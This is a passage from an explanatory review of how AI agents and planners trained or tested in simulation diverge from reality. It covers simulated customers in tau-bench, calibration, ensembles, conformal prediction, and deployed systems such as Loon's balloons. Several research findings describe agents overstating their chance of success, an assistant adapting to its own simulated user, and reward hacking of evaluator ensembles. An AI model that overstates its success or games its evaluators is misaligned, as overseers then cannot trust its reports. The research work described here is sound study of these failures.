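In the air purifier task, the participant answered a request for identification with only a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order the purifier belonged to. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o was simulating the user. GPT-4o confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in one message. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The participant repeatedly pointed out the mistake, while GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and asked the agent to add three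 bags to the wrong reservation.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode", because they volunteer details and rarely push back. This plausibly explains the higher success rates, but the study didn't vary these habits one at a time to see which mattered. It also measured reactions to errors by counting certain words in all of a customer's messages, including those sent when the agent had done nothing wrong.

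### The User-Sim Index

To compare the 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E]/6.

The four D terms cover communication style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features, and each feature scores

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. GPT-4o's politeness, at 49.0% against 15.3%, earns 48 points. E measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match those of the participants. For the ECE, or expected calibration error, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the agent's own confidence.

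The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7. Newer models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A high index doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as when people were compared with other people, but it behaved so differently from them that its index was only 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo had a slightly higher index, 62.1, despite a much larger ECE of 0.339. The ECE alone is therefore the better measure for a developer who only wants to forecast success rates.

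### When customers disagree with the score

After each conversation, the participants judged whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the runs that the program had scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it had scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The automatic score was therefore almost useless for predicting customer satisfaction.

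Both the program and the participants can misjudge whether the agent succeeded. The program accepts only one final database, so it can reject a reasonable alternative solution, and later audits found faulty tasks and scores in this version of τ-bench. A participant may not notice that the agent broke company policy. The success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% both come from the program, so they can be compared with each other, but neither is a forecast of how many customers would be happy.

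Having a language model fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-option scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task completion.

### Attempts to build more realistic customers

Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to behave more like people. The agent succeeded less often with each of these four than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. An agent can't process a return that the simulated customer never requests, so its success rate with these simulators was too low for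 a reason unrelated to its skill.

The researchers also tried to fix a general-purpose simulator, GPT-5-mini, by prompting it on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. Some of its habits became more like people's, with the share of polite messages falling from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

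A larger comparison suggests that realistic behaviour may not be enough for a simulator to reproduce an agent's success rate with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and measured how far the success rates with various simulators were from that figure. With no persona, GPT 5.4 Mini was off by 9 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite by 21. Personas from a method called PPol made both models much harder for a language-model judge to tell apart from people, but increased the errors to 22 and 34 points. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more human while also making the customer less cooperative, or the task harder, than with real people.

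Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, turns what it learns from about 170,000 recorded conversations into instructions for the simulator. With newly generated personas, it reduced Gemini's error to 12 points but left GPT's at 10, about the same as without a persona. A specialised simulator called USP had an error of 54 points when it imitated particular participants, with the agent succeeding only about 7% of the time.

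Specialised simulators can be convincing when they are trained on real customers' conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecommunications company. Volunteers at the company compared whole conversations without knowing which were real. They judged the best model's conversations nearly as realistic as the real ones, though it had only half a billion parameters, and gpt-4o-mini's the least realistic. A trained classifier still detected the best model's conversations with 97.7% accuracy and gpt-4o-mini's with 100%. For single messages, its accuracy fell to 77.9% and 92.9% respectively. The study didn't test whether a support agent succeeds equally often with the simulated and the real customers, which CUE's results suggest is a separate question from realism.

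### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each τ-bench retail task five times in simulation, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, which set the average simulated success rate at 50%.

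With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, so simulation overestimated it by only 5 points overall. Larger errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. Tasks that failed in every simulated run succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks. A task with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about one time in six, so some of the chosen tasks may have scored zero in simulation through bad luck, and fresh simulated runs would then have scored higher. Luck is less likely to explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks. The agent averaged 68% on the full set of retail tasks in simulation, so fresh runs of tasks that had scored 60% would, if anything, tend to score slightly higher.

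Success also varied with the customer's dialect. The success rate was 50.6% for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

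For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was almost exactly right, but at a given level of difficulty the simulator was off by an average of 11.7 points, compared with 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see that the agent served one group worse than the other.

Simulation also gave a misleading picture of why tasks fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent solely responsible for 48.9% of the failures in simulation but only 24.5% of those with people. They held the customer solely responsible for 40.0% of the failures in simulation and 62.2% of those with people, for example because the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. This may help explain the dispute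 over grading in the other study. A participant who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong item can be satisfied with the result even though the database doesn't match the correct outcome.

Both studies found that simulated customers are far too polite, that success rates measured with them can be wrong even where the averages are close, and that results depend on the choice of simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, success on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Prompting worked better for them than for Zhou and colleagues, since telling simulated customers to limit their politeness reduced the error for the groups where it had been largest.

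Each study tested only one agent with people. The results therefore show that tests with simulated customers can give a wrong estimate of an agent's success rate, but not whether they rank agents correctly. The participants were also paid to play a role, and someone who had really lost a refund might be less patient.

### Training with simulated users

These tests used simulated customers only to evaluate the agent. An agent that also trains with a simulated customer can learn habits that work only with that customer.

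Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a larger language model prompted to role-play a person. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on the messages people wrote to chatbots in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Two language models judged each conversation and provided the rewards for reinforcement learning.

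Next, 283 people wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements with the help of two assistants at a time. At each of at least five turns, they saw both responses side by side and chose the better one. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
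| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with role-play | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people showed no preference for the trained assistant. With the fine-tuned user, its advantage over the untrained assistant shrank from 20 points to 12. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had an advantage of about 22 points with that user, and it scored at least as well as the others with every role-playing user. These results are good evidence that the first assistant had adapted to the simulated user it trained with. Flaws in the judges can't easily explain the difference, because both assistants trained with the same judges.

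Suh and colleagues tested the trained assistants on WildBench, an automatically judged test built from real conversations. Doubling the size of the model role-playing the user brought no significant improvement, but increasing the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. Random personas helped, but less than fine-tuning. WildBench may somewhat favour the fine-tuned user because its tasks come from the same collection as that user's training data, but the study with 283 people doesn't have this problem.

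The assistants in this study helped with writing and used no tools. On WildBench, the choice of user made no significant difference to results on mathematics or coding tasks, where a good answer depends less on what the person wants. Suh and colleagues leave tasks like those in τ-bench to future work, so it is unclear whether a customer service agent would benefit similarly.

There is evidence that tool-using agents trained with one kind of simulated user can work well with another. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes an agent trained with simulated users who withheld some of the details it needed. With simulated users who gave full details, it succeeded in 84.1% of tasks, about the same as the 82.3% for an agent trained with those users. Nobody has tested it with people who leave things out naturally. A task is impossible if the simulated user never reveals an essential detail,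 so *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes a check that each user eventually communicates everything the agent needs.

Testing an agent with a second user simulator can show that its score depends on the first. *MIMESIS* (2026) includes a persuasion task on which five versions of an agent scored between 45 and 69 when GPT-5.6 played the user. All five scored 0 when Claude Opus 5 played the user.

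### Simulated software

The tools and websites that an agent uses in training are often simulated too. In τ-bench, ordinary code updates the database. In other systems, a language model predicts what a web page, terminal or tool would return. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a text world model. It describes one system, Simia, in which a language model plays the user, the agent and the software. Simia produced more than 90,000 training steps from a handful of examples, without access to the real software.

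Li and colleagues cite a study in which language models simulating structured text environments predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step tasks would be free of them. Simulators written in code are more consistent, but they produce only the problems their programmers thought to include. Liu and colleagues point out that simulated tools usually return clean and complete results, whereas real services time out, send partial data or refuse requests that come too quickly. They recommend adding such faults during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this form of domain randomisation to tool-using agents, with temporary errors, misspelt requests and misleading tools.

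### Users who write in other languages

Most tests of tool use assume that the user writes in English. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) tested models with requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, while the tools still expected English. The table shows the error rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
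| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Many of these errors occurred even though the model had understood the request and chosen the right tool. For example, an agent might receive a request in Chinese for flights to Beijing, pick the flight search and enter the city's name in Chinese characters, which the search can't match. The low error rates in Igbo fit this explanation. Far less text exists in Igbo than in Chinese, so if poor understanding were the main cause, Igbo should have had the highest error rate of the three languages.

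The models also ranked differently in English and Chinese. GPT-5 made more errors in English than three of the other four models, but the fewest in Chinese. A developer who chose Qwen3-Next over GPT-5 for its English score would get a model that fails on nearly half of Chinese requests, compared with just over a quarter for GPT-5.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) identifies this kind of error by checking separately whether the model called a tool at all, chose the right one, filled in every required field and used the right language. *SEATauBench* (2026) reports that agents' average success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when tool descriptions were in a mixture of five languages instead of English. Most of the drop came when a second language was added.

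## Whether a planner's own confidence reveals the mismatch

A planner that could reliably estimate its own chance of success would have some protection against its simulator's errors. A delivery robot with low confidence in its brakes can slow down, and if an airline agent reports low confidence when it is likely to mishandle a request in Chinese, a person can take over. But a planner trained in simulation usually gets its confidence from the same simulator, so the same errors can affect both its plans and its confidence.

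### What calibration means

A planner's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the planner succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this condition for robot policies as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1,

where C is the confidence the policy reports, and Y is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails. Of all the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, it should complete 80%.

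Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort trials into groups with similar confidence, find the difference between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. (The ECE in the User-Sim Index uses a similar formula but compares two success rates.) Suppose the delivery robot reports only two levels of confidence over its 100 deliveries in the building.

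| Reported confidence | Deliveries | Successes | Success rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 5 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The robot's average confidence, 85%, is only 4 points above its overall success rate of 81%, because it is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

A robot that succeeded on 81% of its deliveries and reported 81% confidence for every one would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which deliveries to check. Making that choice requires discrimination, which means giving lower confidence to failures than to successes. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

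### Chance, too little data and simulator error

Suppose a car brakes 10,000 times from the same speed in a simulator. Its stopping distance averages 30 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m because the tyres, road surface and brake timing vary. But the simulated road has more grip than the real one, where the average is 34 m.

The 10 m spread is uncertainty from chance, which researchers call aleatoric. More simulated stops would measure it more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. Uncertainty from too little data is one part of what researchers call epistemic uncertainty, and here the standard error of the average measures it:

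10/√10,000 = 0.1 m.

The simulation gives a 95% range of 29.8 to 30.2 m for the average stopping distance. The real average is 40 standard errors from the simulated one, because neither the spread nor the standard error includes the simulator's 4 m error.

More simulated data makes the planner's confidence more misleading, because it narrows the range without correcting the simulator's error. With four stops, the standard error would be 5 m, and a 95% range centred on 30 m would run from 20 to 40 m, which happens to include the real average. With 100 stops, the range would be 28 to 32 m, which doesn't include it.

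The error also affects individual stops. If the car keeps 50 m clear, stopping distances follow a normal distribution, and the real spread is also 10 m, the car overruns in 2.3% of simulated stops and 5.5% of real ones. A planner that reports a 97.7% chance of stopping in time is overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, but the car overruns more than twice as often as the planner predicts.

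*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) explains that a simulator of the wrong form remains biased even at its best settings. ("Calibration" here means fitting a simulator's settings to data.) Statisticians can represent this error by adding a discrepancy term to the simulator's output. If a developer thinks the simulated average could be wrong by about 5 m, the total uncertainty becomes √(0.1² + 5²), or about 5 m, and no number of simulated stops will reduce it much. Without such a term, predictions can be what *Calibration of Complex Computer Simulators using Likelihood Emulation* (2014) calls "spuriously precise".

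Real data may not be enough to separate the discrepancy from a wrong setting. If the simulator predicts stops of 30 m and real stops average 34 m, the developer could reduce the simulated grip or add 4 m to every prediction. Both fit the data. At twice the speed, the simulated braking distance is four times as long, so the first correction predicts 136 m and the second 124 m.

### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

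Developers often use an ensemble of networks to estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, and the networks' disagreement can also serve as a penalty during training. Suppose five networks learn from the 10,000 simulated stops and predict average stopping distances of 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 m. They agree closely, but all five predictions are about 4 m too low because the networks learned from the same simulated road, even though their training started from different random parameters.

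*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for this in groups of models that judge answers. Suppose each of J models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the group's mean, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Suppose five models have errors with a standard deviation of σ = 4 m and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.99. Their predictions typically differ from their mean by about 0.4 m, while the mean itself is off by about 4 m. If the errors were independent, the predictions would differ from their mean by about 3.6 m, but the mean would be off by only 1.8 m. The correlated models therefore agree more closely but are less accurate on average. Detecting a shared error requires outside data or assumptions beyond the predictions themselves.

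*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error a group of models shares. The study had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning of error, with an AUC of 0.71 for estimates about one country and 0.87 for differences between two countries. The AUC was higher for differences because much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out.

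Zerhoudi then estimated the shared error from human answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the models disagreed exactly as much as before. Among comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were off by more than 10 points, and excluding the 20% with the most disagreement reduced this only to 54.8%. The models were simulating survey respondents, not planning, but if the result carries over to planners, disagreement would be a better guide to which of two plans is better than to how well either will do.

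Networks can also share errors caused by how they were trained. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, fitted an ensemble to a curve that changes rapidly at one end. The networks missed the rapid changes but largely agreed with one another, and the error appeared in their estimates of random noise instead. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty based on such disagreement as lower bounds.

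However, ensembles can detect some simulator errors. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni, 2025) trained five networks to estimate a constant signal from ten noisy measurements. On data like the training data, their estimates differed by at most about 0.37 standard deviations. When the measurements contained a bump that the simulator never produced, the estimates differed much more.

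The bump made the data look unfamiliar, but not every simulator error has that effect. If a real sensor added the same amount to all ten measurements, the data would look like an ordinary simulated case with a stronger signal, and the networks would probably agree on the wrong value. Alvey and colleagues acknowledge that all the networks could converge on the same wrong answer. A car has the same problem on a slippery road that looks dry, at least until it brakes.

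### Early evidence on changed data and simulated data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well models stay calibrated when the data changes. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on adverts and scrambled some of its input categories. The remedies they tested included temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a number chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on undistorted data, and averaging the predictions of ten networks. The table gives the ECE that each method exceeded on the worst quarter of the changed datasets.

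| Task | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, the ensembles removed more than 60% of the error, so agreement between networks can be a useful signal. On advert clicks, neither remedy helped. These models learned from real data and did no planning, so the study is evidence about changed conditions in general, not specifically about planners trained in simulation.

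Training on simulated data can cause overconfidence even when the simulator is correct. Simulation-based inference estimates which simulator settings could have produced an observation, such as which black hole masses could have produced a gravitational wave. It gives a region of plausible settings, and a 90% region should contain the true settings 90% of the time. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested the main methods on seven problems, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method produced regions that were too small on at least one problem.

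The test cases came from the same simulator as the training data, so a mismatch with reality can't explain this overconfidence, which arose because the methods had learned imperfect approximations. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but many simulations did not guarantee good calibration. The ranges predicted by ensembles of five networks contained the true values more often than those predicted by single networks, though some ensembles were still overconfident. A newer method, *OneFlowSBI* (2026), was calibrated on most of its test problems after 30,000 simulations and clearly overconfident on only one.

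More simulations can therefore correct this kind of overconfidence, but not the kind in the braking example. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that these methods can behave erratically on real data outside the simulator's range. It recommends running the simulator with many settings first and checking that the results cover the real observations.

### Agents and robots that predict their own success

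Language-model agents can state their chance of success in words, but they are often far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for this probability before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Predictions made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made after reviewing the finished work. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

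*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. On one benchmark, the average prediction was too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their predictions, but not enough, so the errors grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

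These studies don't show that training in a simulator caused the overconfidence, because they don't compare the same agent's confidence in simulated and real conditions. A language model could also have learned to sound confident from its training text.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate, at least within a simulator. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for accurate confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, two text-based simulators. Its confidence became a useful early warning of failure, and its success rate did not fall. But the agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, not which attempts at a given task are going wrong. A robot trained this way might report low confidence on stairs but not lower it further when the floor is wet.

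Robot policies that learn by imitation have a different problem. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that copying demonstrations doesn't explicitly teach a policy to predict whether it will succeed, so a robot can keep issuing confident actions after it misses an object. Zollo and Zemel tested a simple way to estimate success, using four policies. They averaged the probabilities that a policy assigned to the parts of its chosen action, and used the average before its first movement as its estimated chance of completing the task. Averaging this estimate over several rewordings of the instruction consistently reduced the calibration error. All the tests were in simulation, and they caution that the results may not apply to real robots.

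Direct evidence on planners is therefore limited. None of these studies trains a planner in a simulator and then compares its predicted chance of success with its success rate on hardware. The closest evidence on real data comes from programs that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images. They don't plan, but a planner could use their estimates to approach the spacecraft. The studies of these programs use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to compute error bars with a statistical guarantee.

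### Conformal prediction step by step

Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance, and its developer wants a limit that will be long enough in 90% of stops.

1. The developer sets aside n stops that the model did not train on, say 99.
2. Each stop gets a score, which here is the actual distance minus the predicted distance.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. With 99 stops and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
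4. For each new stop, the car keeps clear the predicted distance plus that score.

The guarantee holds only if the old and new stops are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the original scores. This is true even if the model is poor, although the limits will then be long. The 90% is an average over all stops, so the limit might be long enough in 98% of stops on dry roads but far fewer on wet ones.

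If all 99 stops come from the simulator, a real stop is no longer exchangeable with them. In the earlier example, the model predicts 30 m and the 90th score is about 12.8 m, so the car keeps about 42.8 m clear. On the real road, that distance is enough in only 81% of stops.

A more precise model can make this worse. Suppose it also uses data on the tyres and road surface, which reduces the spread of its errors from 10 m to 2 m. The limit for a typical stop falls to 32.6 m. If the real road still adds 4 m, only 24% of these stops stay within the limit, because it leaves too little room for the simulator's error.

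### Error bars from synthetic spacecraft images

The same thing happened with SPEED+, a dataset of rendered images of a satellite and real photographs of a mock-up taken in either diffuse or harsh, direct light. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) trained networks on the rendered images and used another 1,000 of them to set 90% error bars for the satellite's orientation. Both versions built on a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. One trained only the final layers on the rendered images, while the other also trained the last stage of the pretrained network.

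| | Final layers only | Last stage as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, rendered images | 60° | 18° |
| Average error, diffuse light | 101° | 67° |
| Average error, direct light | 115° | 88° |
| Size of the 90% error bars | 124–132° | 26–31° |
| Share within them, rendered images | 89–90% | 89–90% |
| Share within them, diffuse light | 64–71% | 22–27% |
| Share within them, direct light | 53–59% | 9–13% |

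The second version was more accurate on every kind of image, but its error bars were much less reliable on real photographs. Using unlabelled photographs to adjust the network's internal averages reduced its errors further but barely improved the error bars, which still contained the true orientation in at most 20% of photographs with direct light. Dolgov deliberately used a simple estimator, so the problem is probably smaller with better ones.

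*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) reports a smaller drop on the same photographs. The network locates 11 points on the satellite and draws a circle around each, larger where it is less confident. The method then finds all the positions and orientations that would put every point inside its circle. Regions meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so for 80.4% of the photographs with diffuse light and 66.0% of those with direct light.

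The result depended heavily on the chosen level. Regions set at 70% contained the truth in only 10.4% of one group and 1.5% of the other, but those set at 95% contained it in more than 96% of both, so a developer who checked only the 95% level would have found no problem.

Sometimes no position fits all the circles, which at least shows that the estimate is unreliable. But at the 90% level, 8.0% of the photographs with diffuse light and 18.1% of those with direct light produced a plausible region that didn't contain the true position.

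Chenni and colleagues reduced these silent failures by restyling the rendered images to look like the photographs before setting the error bars. Restyling doesn't move the satellite, so the original labels remain correct. At the 90% level, the regions then contained the truth in 92.4% to 93.6% of photographs, and silent failures fell to about 3%. The regions also became much larger. In two example photographs, the typical circle's radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

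The researchers trained the restyling programs on the same photographs they used for testing, though without the labels, and a real mission may not have such representative images in advance. The method also corrects only the appearance of a simulation, not physical properties such as how slippery a road is.

### Recalibration and alarms on real machines

If a robot can record whether its real attempts succeed, its developer can recalibrate its confidence. Platt scaling replaces each confidence c with

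1/(1 + e^−(ac + b)),

choosing a and b to fit the recorded outcomes. The robot's actions stay the same. In simulation-based inference, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports that a small set of real observations can make estimates more robust to simulator errors.

Recalibration works only while conditions resemble those in the recorded attempts. Suppose the delivery robot always reports 99%, but succeeds 98% of the time on dry floors and 50% on wet ones. If a tenth of the recorded attempts were on wet floors, recalibration would change 99% to about 93%. That matches the robot's average success rate in those attempts, but would be far too high in a week when most floors were wet.

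Two versions of conformal prediction allow for changing conditions. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new conditions, but as Dolgov points out, it needs the recorded and new conditions to overlap. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error bars after each mistake. A spacecraft in orbit can't use it because nobody tells it the correct answer, but a car can measure its own stopping distance every time it brakes.

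Other methods raise an alarm when a robot's behaviour or surroundings look unusual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets the alarm's threshold from successful runs, so that it interrupts at most a chosen share of new successful runs. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a similar threshold for a two-armed robot and warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors can invalidate the guarantee.

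Setting the threshold in a simulator carries the same risk as it did with the spacecraft images. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a robot policy that does not act when its options look too risky, an assessment based partly on force limits from simulation. Its developers haven't tested it on a real robot, and they call the transfer of those limits to hardware "the central open question".

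## What deployed systems show

A trial with 50 attempts will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Systems in regular use run for much longer and meet conditions that nobody planned, so they can reveal faults that laboratory trials miss. Planners trained in simulation have steered internet balloons, raced drones against champions, flown a fighter aircraft and ordered stock for a large retailer.

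### Reading a field record

A longer accident-free record rules out lower accident rates. If the delivery robot has an accident rate of p per delivery, its chance of completing n deliveries without an accident is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = 3. After 300 deliveries without an accident, the true rate could still be about one in 100. After 30,000, it could still be about one in 10,000.

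Operators are also more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 20 companies adopt planners that are no better than their old ones, and each measures the improvement with a random error of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results would be an improvement of about 9 points. If only that company publishes, readers will see a large improvement that doesn't exist, for the same reason that the best of many simulated scores is too high.

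Many deployment records lack a comparison group, so a simpler planner might have done equally well. A system can also operate without failures because a human supervisor or a safety system stepped in whenever the planner made a mistake.

### Balloons that steer by changing height

Loon, a sister company of Google, provided mobile internet from balloons about 20 km above the ground. A balloon can only rise, sink or stay level, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. It can measure the wind only along its own path, and forecasts for other heights are not always accurate.

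In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues describe a controller that learned to navigate balloons by trial and error. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it practised for tens of millions of simulated hours. The simulator used historical wind records, which have gaps, so the researchers added random noise to produce a range of possible winds, according to Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*. The real data therefore went in before training, and Candido doesn't mention correcting the simulator with data from the learned controller's own flights.

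In July 2019 Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and a second one nearby with StationSeeker, a set of rules that its engineers had refined for years. The balloon with the learned controller consistently stayed closer to the target. One pair of balloons is weak evidence, since one could have had better winds, so Loon ran a longer test over the Pacific, choosing a location where StationSeeker was known to work very well. The learned controller steered a group of balloons for 39 days and nearly 3,000 total flight hours, with the goal of keeping them within 50 km of a fixed point.

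The learned controller kept its balloons within range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker headed straight for the target and often overshot, while the learned controller drifted slowly inside the permitted area. This is the operator's own account, but Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had also spent years working on StationSeeker.

Loon then moved the learned controller into regular service. Candido says that the change went smoothly and reports no failure caused by a difference between simulation and reality. However, the controller worked within limits. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) explains that the navigation system treated the air above a storm as a no-fly zone up to a safe height, which was at least 5,000 feet (1,500 m) above the highest cloud top nearby. The main navigation software ran in data centres. If a balloon lost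 contact, simpler software on board held the last instructed height and kept the pressure safe, then began a descent after a set time, such as three hours. Engineers supervised the fleet day and night.

Loon closed in 2021 because building a profitable business proved slower and riskier than it had hoped. It published data from nearly 2,100 flights, and *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) introduced a public simulator so that other researchers could work on the same problem.

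### A drone that raced three champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that raced human champions using only its own camera and motion sensors (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

Swift's simulator included detailed models of the battery, motors and airflow, with settings fitted to real flights. The researchers then corrected the remaining mismatch with reality in four steps.

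1. They trained a policy in the simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.
2. The policy flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position.
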